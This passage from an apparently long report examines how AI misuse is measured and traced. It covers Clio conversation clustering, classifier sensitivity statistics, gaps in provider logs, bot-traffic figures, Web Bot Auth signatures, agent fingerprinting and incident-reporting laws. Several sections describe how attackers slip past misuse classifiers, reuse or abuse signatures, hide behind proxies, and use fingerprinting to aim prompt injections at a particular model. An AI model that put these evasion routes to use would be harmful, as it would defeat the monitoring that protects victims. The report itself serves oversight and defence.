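6. Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real misuse is probably harder to classify, because attackers often disguise their purpose. Clio costs an estimated $48.81 per 100,000 conversations to run.

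Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on a random sample of one million conversations and reported that over 10% concerned web and mobile app development. They gave no comparable share for fraud or hacking. This version of Clio would be poorly suited to estimating one, because k-means puts every conversation in some group. A handful of requests for phishing emails might join thousands of requests for marketing emails and not appear in the group's description. The HDBSCAN method that Prasad and colleagues used for robocalls would instead discard the phishing requests as outliers. If the phishing requests did form a separate group, Clio would delete it for being too small. Tamkin and colleagues also caution that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

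Anthropic therefore runs Clio differently for safety work. This version drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and it can link results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised employees may see the results. In one investigation, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts had asked for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated network that produced spam for search engines. Other results led investigators to accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

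Clio's grouping of conversations, like the grouping of robocalls by audio, can reveal that seemingly unrelated events belong to one campaign. Clio handles reworded messages better because it groups conversations by meaning rather than exact wording. But if spammers also varied the topic, their conversations might end up in many groups.

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for errors in the company's safety classifiers. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each conversation was on a scale of 1 to 5, then compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Where the two measures disagreed, the classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons, and had flagged only 31% of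 the conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

That 31% applies to one group that the researchers selected because it looked problematic, so it is not the classifiers' overall sensitivity. The comparison also treats Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings as correct, so a well-disguised scam that both the model and the classifiers miss won't count as an error.

### Why unflagged conversations dominate the uncertainty

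Rare misuse is hard to estimate, even with complete logs. Suppose a provider has 10 million conversations in a month, 200 of which are misuse. Reviewers who read a random sample of 100,000 would find two on average, and none about 14% of the time. If they found exactly two, they would correctly estimate a total of 200, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 24 to 720.

A classifier makes the search far more efficient. Suppose it flags 10,000 conversations, including 160 of the 200 cases of misuse. Reviewers read all of the flagged conversations and a random sample of the others:

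| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Cases of misuse | 160 | 40 |
| Share that is misuse | 1.6% | 0.0004% |
| Conversations that reviewers read | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Cases they can expect to find | 160 | 0.4 |

Reviewers find one case in every 63 flagged conversations they read, compared with one in every 50,000 conversations read at random. Flagging is therefore an excellent way to find accounts to ban. But 160 underestimates the total number of cases by a fifth, and the reviewers have no good way of knowing this.

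The sample of unflagged conversations will contain no misuse about 67% of the time. Even then, there could be up to about 300 missed cases at 95% confidence, so the provider could conclude only that the total was between 160 and 460. Each case found in the sample would represent about 100 in the full group, so finding one would raise the estimate from 160 to 260, and no sample result would give the correct total of 200.

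Reading the flagged conversations more carefully can't narrow this range, because all the sampling error comes from the unflagged ones. To estimate the 40 missed cases to within 50%, reviewers would have to read about 2.8 million unflagged conversations. Lowering the classifier's threshold would catch some of the 40, but reviewers could not estimate the number still missed any more precisely. If they sampled 100,000 of the remaining conversations and found no misuse, there could still be nearly 300 missed cases.

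At Clio's 2024 cost, a model could read all 10 million conversations for about $4,900. That would remove the sampling error, but the model's sensitivity would also be unknown. If the model missed the same disguised requests as the classifier, the provider would be no closer to the true total.

A more practical approach is to plant known cases by having testers run simulated scams and attacks from ordinary accounts, without telling the people who operate the classifier. If the classifier caught 160 of 200 planted cases, its sensitivity would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 85%. Dividing the 160 real cases by these sensitivities would give a total between about 190 and 215. This range is much narrower, but it assumes that planted cases are as hard to detect as real ones. Testers can imitate known methods but will probably do worse at imitating attackers nobody has caught.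 Repeating the tests after every update would also help separate changes in misuse from changes in the classifier.

### Misuse outside a provider's logs

Even a perfect classifier can only examine conversations the provider has, which excludes those with self-hosted models. The logs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would also miss most ARTEX attacks, because the operators mostly chose Chinese models. Google's exploit_agent combined self-hosted models with leading commercial ones, so a provider might have logged only part of its work.

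This gap can make a provider's figures misleading over time. If stricter safeguards lead 100 criminals to switch from a commercial model to a self-hosted one, the provider will correctly record a fall in misuse on its service, but the number of victims may stay the same. Anthropic reports finding no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Claude Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards. The safeguards may be working, but attackers may also have chosen other models or avoided detection. As Tamkin and colleagues point out, Clio can't prove that a type of behaviour is absent.

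Server honeypots could help estimate how much misuse a provider's records miss. Suppose traps like Shibboleth identified the models behind 200 attacking agents, and 20 of them ran on one provider's models. If that provider had confirmed 500 attacking accounts, the total across all models would be about 5,000. This assumes that attackers are equally likely to reach the traps whichever model they use, and that each agent corresponds to one account. Both assumptions are doubtful, but the calculation would give a rough idea of whether self-hosted models account for a tenth of attacks or most of them.

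A provider's analysis can also miss attacks because the provider doesn't keep the data. Clio's published results cover only the free and individual paid versions of Claude.ai. For safety investigations, Anthropic also runs it on some of the traffic from customers' own software, but not on certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations whose contracts forbid data retention. A provider that can't keep conversations could still run a classifier on them as they arrive, but it couldn't later read a sample of the unflagged ones to check what the classifier had missed.

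Estimates that exclude business accounts may miss some misuse. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI access keys from victims' systems and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If a stolen key belonged to a customer whose data the provider didn't retain, the misuse would probably be missing from any later analysis.

Criminals may also divide a task among several accounts or providers. The proxy network with over 20,000 accounts spread its traffic across Anthropic's own service and other companies' cloud platforms. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. If someone plans a scam with one provider's model, writes the messages with another's and makes the images with a third's, each provider may see only a part that looks harmless. If all three recognise the scam, adding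 up their cases will count one operation three times.

Finally, many requests don't reveal what the user intends to do. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers most often use AI for research and troubleshooting, as ordinary users do. One group told Gemini that it was a network security expert examining a router for flaws, and a genuine expert could have sent the same prompt. One person can also do both legitimate and criminal security work. An attacker in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that he had also broken into and extorted.

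Anthropic has a programme that lets security professionals verify their identity before doing such work. This could give analysts a group of mostly legitimate users, and the rate at which a classifier flags them would help estimate its false alarms. Unverified users would still be a mix of legitimate users and people misusing the model, since many students and hobbyists won't apply. To account for this, a provider could publish one rate for clear misuse and another that also includes ambiguous requests, so readers could compare them to see how much the estimate depends on judgement.

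### Independent access to the records

Outside researchers can't currently check most of these figures. The provider decides what counts as misuse, how hard to look for it and which cases to publish. It also has a commercial interest in the result, because a low rate makes its product look safe, while dramatic cases can make its models look powerful and its investigators effective. Researchers with access to the records could draw their own sample of unflagged conversations and apply the same definition of misuse to several companies' records.

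The main objection to reviewing a random sample is privacy. People discuss their health, relationships and employers' secrets with chatbots, and few expect a stranger to read the conversation. Almost all the conversations in a random sample would come from innocent users. In the invented example, reviewers would read 100,000 unflagged conversations and probably find no misuse.

Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the groups that Clio produced from 5,000 conversations, but they acknowledge that they can't formally guarantee privacy because Clio produces free text. Their test measured accidental leaks, whereas *CLIOPATRA* considers someone who deliberately tries to extract private information. Clio also protects individuals by removing groups below a minimum size, but this makes rare misuse harder to measure because it would be in those small groups. Anthropic's safety team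 turns the minimum off for this reason.

Researchers can calculate a misuse rate without reading conversations if they have the total number of conversations, the number the classifier flagged, the number of flagged conversations that reviewers confirmed as misuse, and the size and result of a random sample of unflagged conversations. Counts are much easier to protect than text. The provider could add a small random error to a count of misusing accounts, which would make it hard to infer whether any particular account was included. An error of one or two would hardly matter in a total of 160.

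Outsiders would still have to trust the reviewers. An auditor could check their decisions by reading a few hundred conversations on the provider's premises, under the same restrictions as its employees. This would be much less intrusive than giving researchers a copy of the logs, but it would require rules on which auditors qualify and what they may take away.

Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Tamkin and colleagues write that competitors could learn about a provider's customers from its usage data. This is a good reason to withhold detailed traffic figures, but not to withhold a rate, because readers couldn't tell from "twenty cases per million conversations" whether the company had 10 million conversations or 10 billion. The auditor could check the total confidentially.

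A better objection to publishing a classifier's sensitivity is that attackers could learn which kinds of misuse it often misses. Publishing the sensitivity for each type of attack would be risky, especially soon after testing. An average across broad categories, published after a delay, would reveal much less. Anthropic has already accepted some of this risk by publishing how often its classifiers flagged particular groups of conversations.

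Legal requirements could make companies' misuse rates easier to compare. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) follows templates set by EU rules and covers content moderation on parts of Claude.ai. Similar templates for misuse rates could require every provider to use the same definitions and to report how its classifier performed on a common set of planted cases. Without them, a company that searched thoroughly and published a high rate could look worse than a competitor that barely searched.

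## Identifying and tracing AI agents across the internet

Even if every AI company published a reliable misuse rate, the owner of a website under attack would not know whose model was behind the attack. Phone investigators can use carriers' records, call signatures and traceback. Each has a rough counterpart for AI agents, but these work together less well.

Tracing an agent differs from tracing a phone call mainly because the agent's web requests usually don't pass through the AI provider, whereas a call starts with the carrier that has the caller's account. The provider exchanges text with the harness, and the harness contacts the website from whatever computer it runs on. The information an originating carrier would have is therefore split between two companies. The AI provider has one account and the instructions, while the company hosting the computer has another account and possibly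 a record of the computer's connections. Only a provider that also runs the agent's browser, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Agent, has both sets of information.

### What network operators count

The closest thing to a terminating carrier is a content delivery network (CDN), a company that stores copies of websites' content on servers around the world and passes requests it can't answer from those copies on to the sites. Cloudflare employees Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that more than 20% of the web sits behind Cloudflare's CDN. Cloudflare reports handling more than 129 million web requests per second at peak in 2025. Traffic totals like these provide the kind of denominator that honeypots lack, but the published figures mostly count something other than agents.

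In June 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive announced that bots had overtaken humans in web traffic. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) reported that "agentic bots" made up 57.4% of all web traffic. IBM's *The web's top user?* gives nearly the same figure, 57.6%, but correctly attributes it to bots in general, which include search engine crawlers and other long-established programs. VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* explains that the figure covers only requests for web pages, not for the images and scripts that a browser loads with them.

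| Operator and period | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, June 2026 | All bots, among requests for web pages | about 57% |
| Cloudflare, July–September 2026 | All bots, among all web requests | 35.5% |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | AI bots, among requests for web pages | 4.2% |
| Fastly, January 2026 | All bots, among all web requests | 49% |
| Fastly, January 2026 | Identified AI bots, among all web requests | under 0.1% |

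The second row comes from TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). The different denominator could explain the whole gap between the first two rows. Suppose bots request 57 pages and humans request 43. If bots load one additional file per page and human browsers load four additional files, bots make 114 of the 329 requests, or 35%.

The last row follows from Fastly's *AI, Bots, and the Agentic Future of the Web* (2026). Fastly, another CDN, classifies 99% of bot requests as "unwanted" and finds that AI accounts for 8% of the rest. The 99% is not an abuse rate, because "unwanted" covers any automation that Fastly can't verify, such as ordinary programs that fetch data, as well as malicious scanners and bots that give a false name. An unidentified AI agent would be classified as unwanted or, if it used a normal browser convincingly, counted as human.

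Bots made up only about 29% of Fastly's requests in the third quarter of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Fastly report finds bot traffic now makes up nearly a third* (2025). A rise of 20 percentage points by January would be surprisingly fast, since the bot share of all requests on Cloudflare rose by only about five points over a full year. A change in how Fastly detects or defines bots probably explains part of the increase.

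Operators that separate AI bots by purpose find that most are not agents. Weiss and colleagues call all non-human traffic "agent traffic", but they report that 52% of requests from crawlers (programs that collect web pages in bulk) were for AI training in June 2026. Crawlers with mixed purposes made another 36%. Cloudflare Radar's *2025 Year in Review* has a separate category for bots that carry out a task for a user. This category is closer to agents, but it would also include a chatbot that fetches one page to answer a question. The chart shows normalised volume, so readers can see changes but not totals.

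Trends in agent traffic conflict. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) summarises a report by the security company HUMAN, which found that agent traffic grew enormously in 2025 but remained a tiny percentage of the total. Akamai, a third CDN, recorded a decline in agent traffic around December 2025, while AI bot traffic as a whole grew by 185 million requests a day. Traffic to the 20 Akamai customers with the most AI bot traffic grew by 203 million requests a day, so traffic to its other customers combined must have fallen by about 18 million. A few popular websites can evidently determine the overall trend. *AI traffic on Fastly network jumps 30% in five months* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AI traffic of all kinds on Fastly's network grew by about 30% between January and May 2026, 6.5 times as fast as human traffic.

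None of these operators reports what share of agents commit fraud or break into computers, and they may not recognise most agents. In *FP-Agent*, Wang and Vekaria (2026) had seven browsing agents book flights, shop and use a forum on a test website, and Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Agents would be easier to count if they identified themselves reliably. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets them do so with a cryptographic signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the process:

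1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public key at a web address, usually a reserved one on its own domain.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key. The signature must cover the website's name, the address of the public key, and the times when the signature was created and expires.
3. The website, or a CDN acting for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can store the key for later requests.

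A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major state that a signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. They also advise against keys tied to individual people. A website would therefore learn which service an agent belongs to, but not which of the service's customers sent it.

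The standard is still a draft. Meunier and Major last updated their version in August 2026, and a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, replaced it with its own draft in September. The group had aimed to submit its specifications by the end of April, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*.

Some companies already use the system. The same post reports that Cloudflare checks the signatures. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) reports signature headers on requests from ChatGPT Agent, one of six agents tested. Cloudflare Radar's *AI Insights* tracks how many of 200,000 leading domains have adopted standards for agents, but that count doesn't measure what share of agents sign their requests, and no operator appears to have published that figure.

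### Comparison with signed phone calls

| | STIR/SHAKEN | Web Bot Auth |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | A carrier, normally the originating one | The agent's operator |
| Who may sign | Carriers that an industry body has authorised | Anyone who can publish a key on the web |
| What the signature vouches for | The caller ID, at level A, B or C | A link between the request and a web address |
| Legal duty to sign | Yes, in the US and Canada | No |
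| Loss along the route | Older phone equipment removes the signature | A proxy can remove it or alter the signed parts |
| Withdrawal | The industry body can remove a carrier | The operator can remove its own key |
| Path to the customer | The signing carrier's records, at levels A and B | The operator's records, if it kept any |

Attackers have little reason to sign their agents' requests. Many robocalls carry signatures because carriers must add them, but an agent's operator can omit the signature. Websites can't treat unsigned requests as suspicious, since ordinary browsers don't sign theirs. Meunier and Major write that a missing signature gives a website no information about the sender.

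Abusers can get a valid signature in several ways. A fraudster could give instructions to a reputable company's agent, which would sign his requests, much as a robocaller who rents a number correctly receives level A. He could also register a domain, publish his own key and abandon both when websites start blocking them. The protocol doesn't try to prevent this. A stolen key would remain usable until websites refreshed their stored copies, because the draft has no way to revoke it immediately.

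Someone who observes a signed request may be able to reuse it. If the signature covers only the website's name, it is valid for any page on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and the *web-bot-auth* post reports that Cloudflare recommends about a minute.

Signatures could still help measure misuse by known services. If a group of websites received a million signed requests from one company's agent and found 20 fraudulent orders, they could calculate a fraud rate and compare it with another company's. The websites would need a common definition of fraud, and the rate would not cover unsigned agents. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators state an agent's purpose and expected request rate, so websites could check whether its behaviour matched.

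### Recognising agents from their actions

Websites can try to identify agents that don't cooperate. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested whether a website could identify the model controlling a browser. They gave 14 models the same harness and had each complete 1,050 tasks, which involved finding information on Wikipedia or shopping on Amazon. A script recorded the agents' clicks, scrolling, key presses and timing.

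The researchers trained a classifier on half of the tasks and tested it on a quarter. They report F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity and equal 1 only if both are perfect. Scores for individual models ranged from 0.45 to 0.96, compared with about 0.07 for random guessing. On average, the classifier scored 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.72 after 100 and 0.75 with the complete record.

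These scores depend heavily on the harness. When the researchers trained the classifier on one harness and tested it on another, its score fell almost to chance. Training on both raised the score to between 0.74 and 0.81. An attacker who wrote a new harness could probably avoid recognition until someone collected samples from it. Random pauses between actions also hurt the original classifier, but retraining it on records with pauses restored most of its performance.

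The classifier had much more trouble with models missing from its training data. The researchers left out one model at a time and measured how well the classifier flagged it as unfamiliar. They used AUROC, the probability that a random record from the new model is rated more unfamiliar than a random record from a known one. Guessing would score 0.5. Most results exceeded 0.6, and the best was 0.84. But Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when it was in the training data, scored only 0.38 on one shopping test. A website using this method might confidently mistake a new model for a known one.

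In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried to identify whole agents instead of models. Six agents and three traditional crawlers each visited a test website 30 times, and 30 people each visited it once. The pages included a button that appeared only when the mouse moved over a panel, and a quiz whose visible answers differed from the labels in the page's code.

Fayolle and colleagues recorded 1,383 visits to test websites by people, six agents and older automation tools. Both teams compared several types of evidence, including the list of supported encryption methods that a program sends when it starts a connection using TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. This list varies between programs.

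| Evidence | Accuracy, Kang and colleagues | Accuracy, Fayolle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 85.7% | – |
| Internet address and network | – | 59.6% |
| TLS | 76.7% | 45.4% |
| Request headers | 82.0% | – |
| Browser properties, including headers | – | 93.1% |
| Behaviour on the page | 100% | – |
| All evidence combined | 100% | 99.3% |

Browser properties can reveal which agent is visiting a site. ChatGPT Agent always had a screen of 1280 × 960 pixels and reported 13 processor cores, a combination that no other visitor had. Kang and colleagues found that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT looked almost identical at the network level but moved the mouse and typed differently. Fayolle and colleagues found that some agents' "stealth" modes introduced inconsistencies that made the agents easier to detect.

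The near-perfect scores probably overstate how well these methods would work on real traffic. Fayolle and colleagues split their visits at random between training and testing, so the classifier was tested on the same few setups it was trained on. Kang and colleagues' human participants all used one laptop, so the network evidence may identify that laptop rather than human visitors in general. Their behavioural evidence doesn't have this problem, but it includes which pages a visitor reached. Four of the agents skipped the last scenario in every run, which may have made them easier to identify. Neither team tested its classifier on an agent that was absent from the training data, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that new versions could reduce accuracy.

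Classifying all 30 people in a test correctly is weak evidence that a classifier has a low false-alarm rate. A classifier that wrongly flagged 9% of people would still have a 6% chance of classifying all 30 correctly. On a website with a million human visits, it could produce 90,000 false alarms, which would hide any small population of agents. Websites would need to test such classifiers on many thousands of people with different computers before using them to estimate how common agents are.

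Identifying an agent doesn't show that it is being misused. An agent that books a train ticket for its owner and one that books with a stolen card may leave the same fingerprint. Fingerprints would be more useful for linking incidents, just as shared audio helps link robocalls. If the same unusual configuration appeared in 50 fraudulent orders at different shops, investigators would have a reason to look for a common operator.

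### From a harmful action to an account

To trace an agent, an investigator would start with the target's logs and look for records at other companies that match:

- **Hosting.** The visitor's internet address leads to a network and often to a hosting company, which may have the customer's name, payment details and a list of connections. Connections to an AI provider at the time of the attack would show whom to ask next.
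- **Request times.** An agent often acts just after it receives a reply from its model, so the provider can look for an account whose replies fit the times in the target's logs.
- **Keys.** The provider's records link each request to an API key, and the key to an account.
- **Payment.** A card or bank account may identify the person who paid, and may link several accounts to each other.

Matching the times of a target's logged actions to the times of a model's replies could quickly narrow the search for an agent. Suppose a target logs ten actions, each within two seconds after a model's reply. An unrelated agent that gets a reply every ten seconds has roughly a one-in-five chance of matching any one action, so its chance of matching all ten is about one in ten million. Among 100,000 running agents, the provider would expect 0.01 false matches. This assumes accurate clocks and independent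 actions. This method would not work if the agent started a scanning program that then sent thousands of requests by itself.

If the provider stores conversations, it could instead search them for the target's address, which will often appear in the agent's instructions or tool output. The investigator would still have to know which provider to ask, or ask all of them, and could use fingerprinting to decide where to start.

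Tracing an agent to the person behind it can fail at each step. Fayolle and colleagues found that two cloud-based agents, BrowserUse and Skyvern, visited the researchers' websites through 35 and 34 different networks, respectively, because they used residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. The address in the target's logs would then belong to a household, and only the proxy company or the agent's operator could identify the customer. Tracing a stolen API key leads to the victim of the theft, and tracing a resold key leads to the reseller.

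Investigators have sometimes identified an attacker's software because the attacker made a mistake. In one case that Pasquini and colleagues cite, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 identified the model and harness from logs and configuration files the attacker had accidentally left exposed. Without such a mistake, investigators need cooperation from companies that have no common duty to trace an attack, much as phone investigators did before 2019.

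Web Bot Auth would help trace part of a request's route. If an agent used another company's remote browser, both could sign the request, so a website would know which two operators to ask. But this works only if both choose to sign, and the second signature doesn't prove that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

### Duties to report incidents

Governments have begun to require incident reports from AI companies, but these duties differ from traceback in what triggers them:

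| Rule | What triggers it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US phone traceback | A request about a particular call | 24 hours for each carrier |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident linked to the system | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for severe disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident involving the model | "Without undue delay" |
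| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | A serious incident | None |

The EU's rules for high-risk systems cover uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, so they usually wouldn't apply to a general chatbot that someone misuses for fraud. The rules also have little practical effect yet, because an amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duty to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models already applies. A voluntary EU code of practice sets specific deadlines for these reports, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

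California's law covers only certain incidents that cause death or injury, dangerous deception by a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The theft of 67,000 people's data in the ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions would probably not qualify. The state will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027, but these will count only a few extreme events, so they can't show how common ordinary misuse is.

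The Paris Call is a non-binding pledge. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Who can start the process matters more than the deadlines. A phone investigator chooses a suspicious call and requires the carrier to answer an inquiry about it, whereas an AI company reports only after it learns of an incident and decides it is serious enough. These rules give a victim who has logs of an attack no right to ask whether a company's model was used. A traceback duty for AI could let an authorised body send providers a target's address and a list of times, and require a yes-or-no answer within a day. The account holder's name could remain confidential until a court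 ordered its release.

### Anonymity, surveillance and self-hosted models

Such a duty would require providers to keep records of where agents go, even though most agents work for innocent people. These records could reveal which clinics, political groups or job sites someone had asked an agent to visit. Providers could partly solve this by encrypting the records, as Jäger would for phone calls, so that investigators could look up only visits they already knew about. Websites with many visitors would still need strict limits on lookups, because they could otherwise identify everyone who sent an agent to them.

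If websites began to reject unsigned automated requests, small developers might have to seek approval from the few CDNs that handle most requests, and people whose browsers looked unusual could lose access too. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let websites distinguish wanted from unwanted bots, and limit their requests, without tying a request to a particular sender. It would protect anonymity better than Web Bot Auth, but for the same reason it would help little in tracing an attack.

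Fingerprinting doesn't require consent, and it can also help attackers. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that a malicious website could identify a visitor's model, then show it a prompt injection known to work on that model, or pages designed to make an expensive model use as much computing time as possible. Publishing a good method for recognising criminal agents may therefore also make ordinary users' agents easier to attack.

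Traceback is hardest when attackers host the model themselves, because no AI provider has an account or log to search. A fingerprint might identify the model, but thousands of people may have the same copy. Investigators can still follow leads through the hosting company, the proxy service and the payments, as they would for an attack without AI. But if the model runs on the attacker's own computer or one hijacked from another victim, hosting records may not lead to the person responsible.
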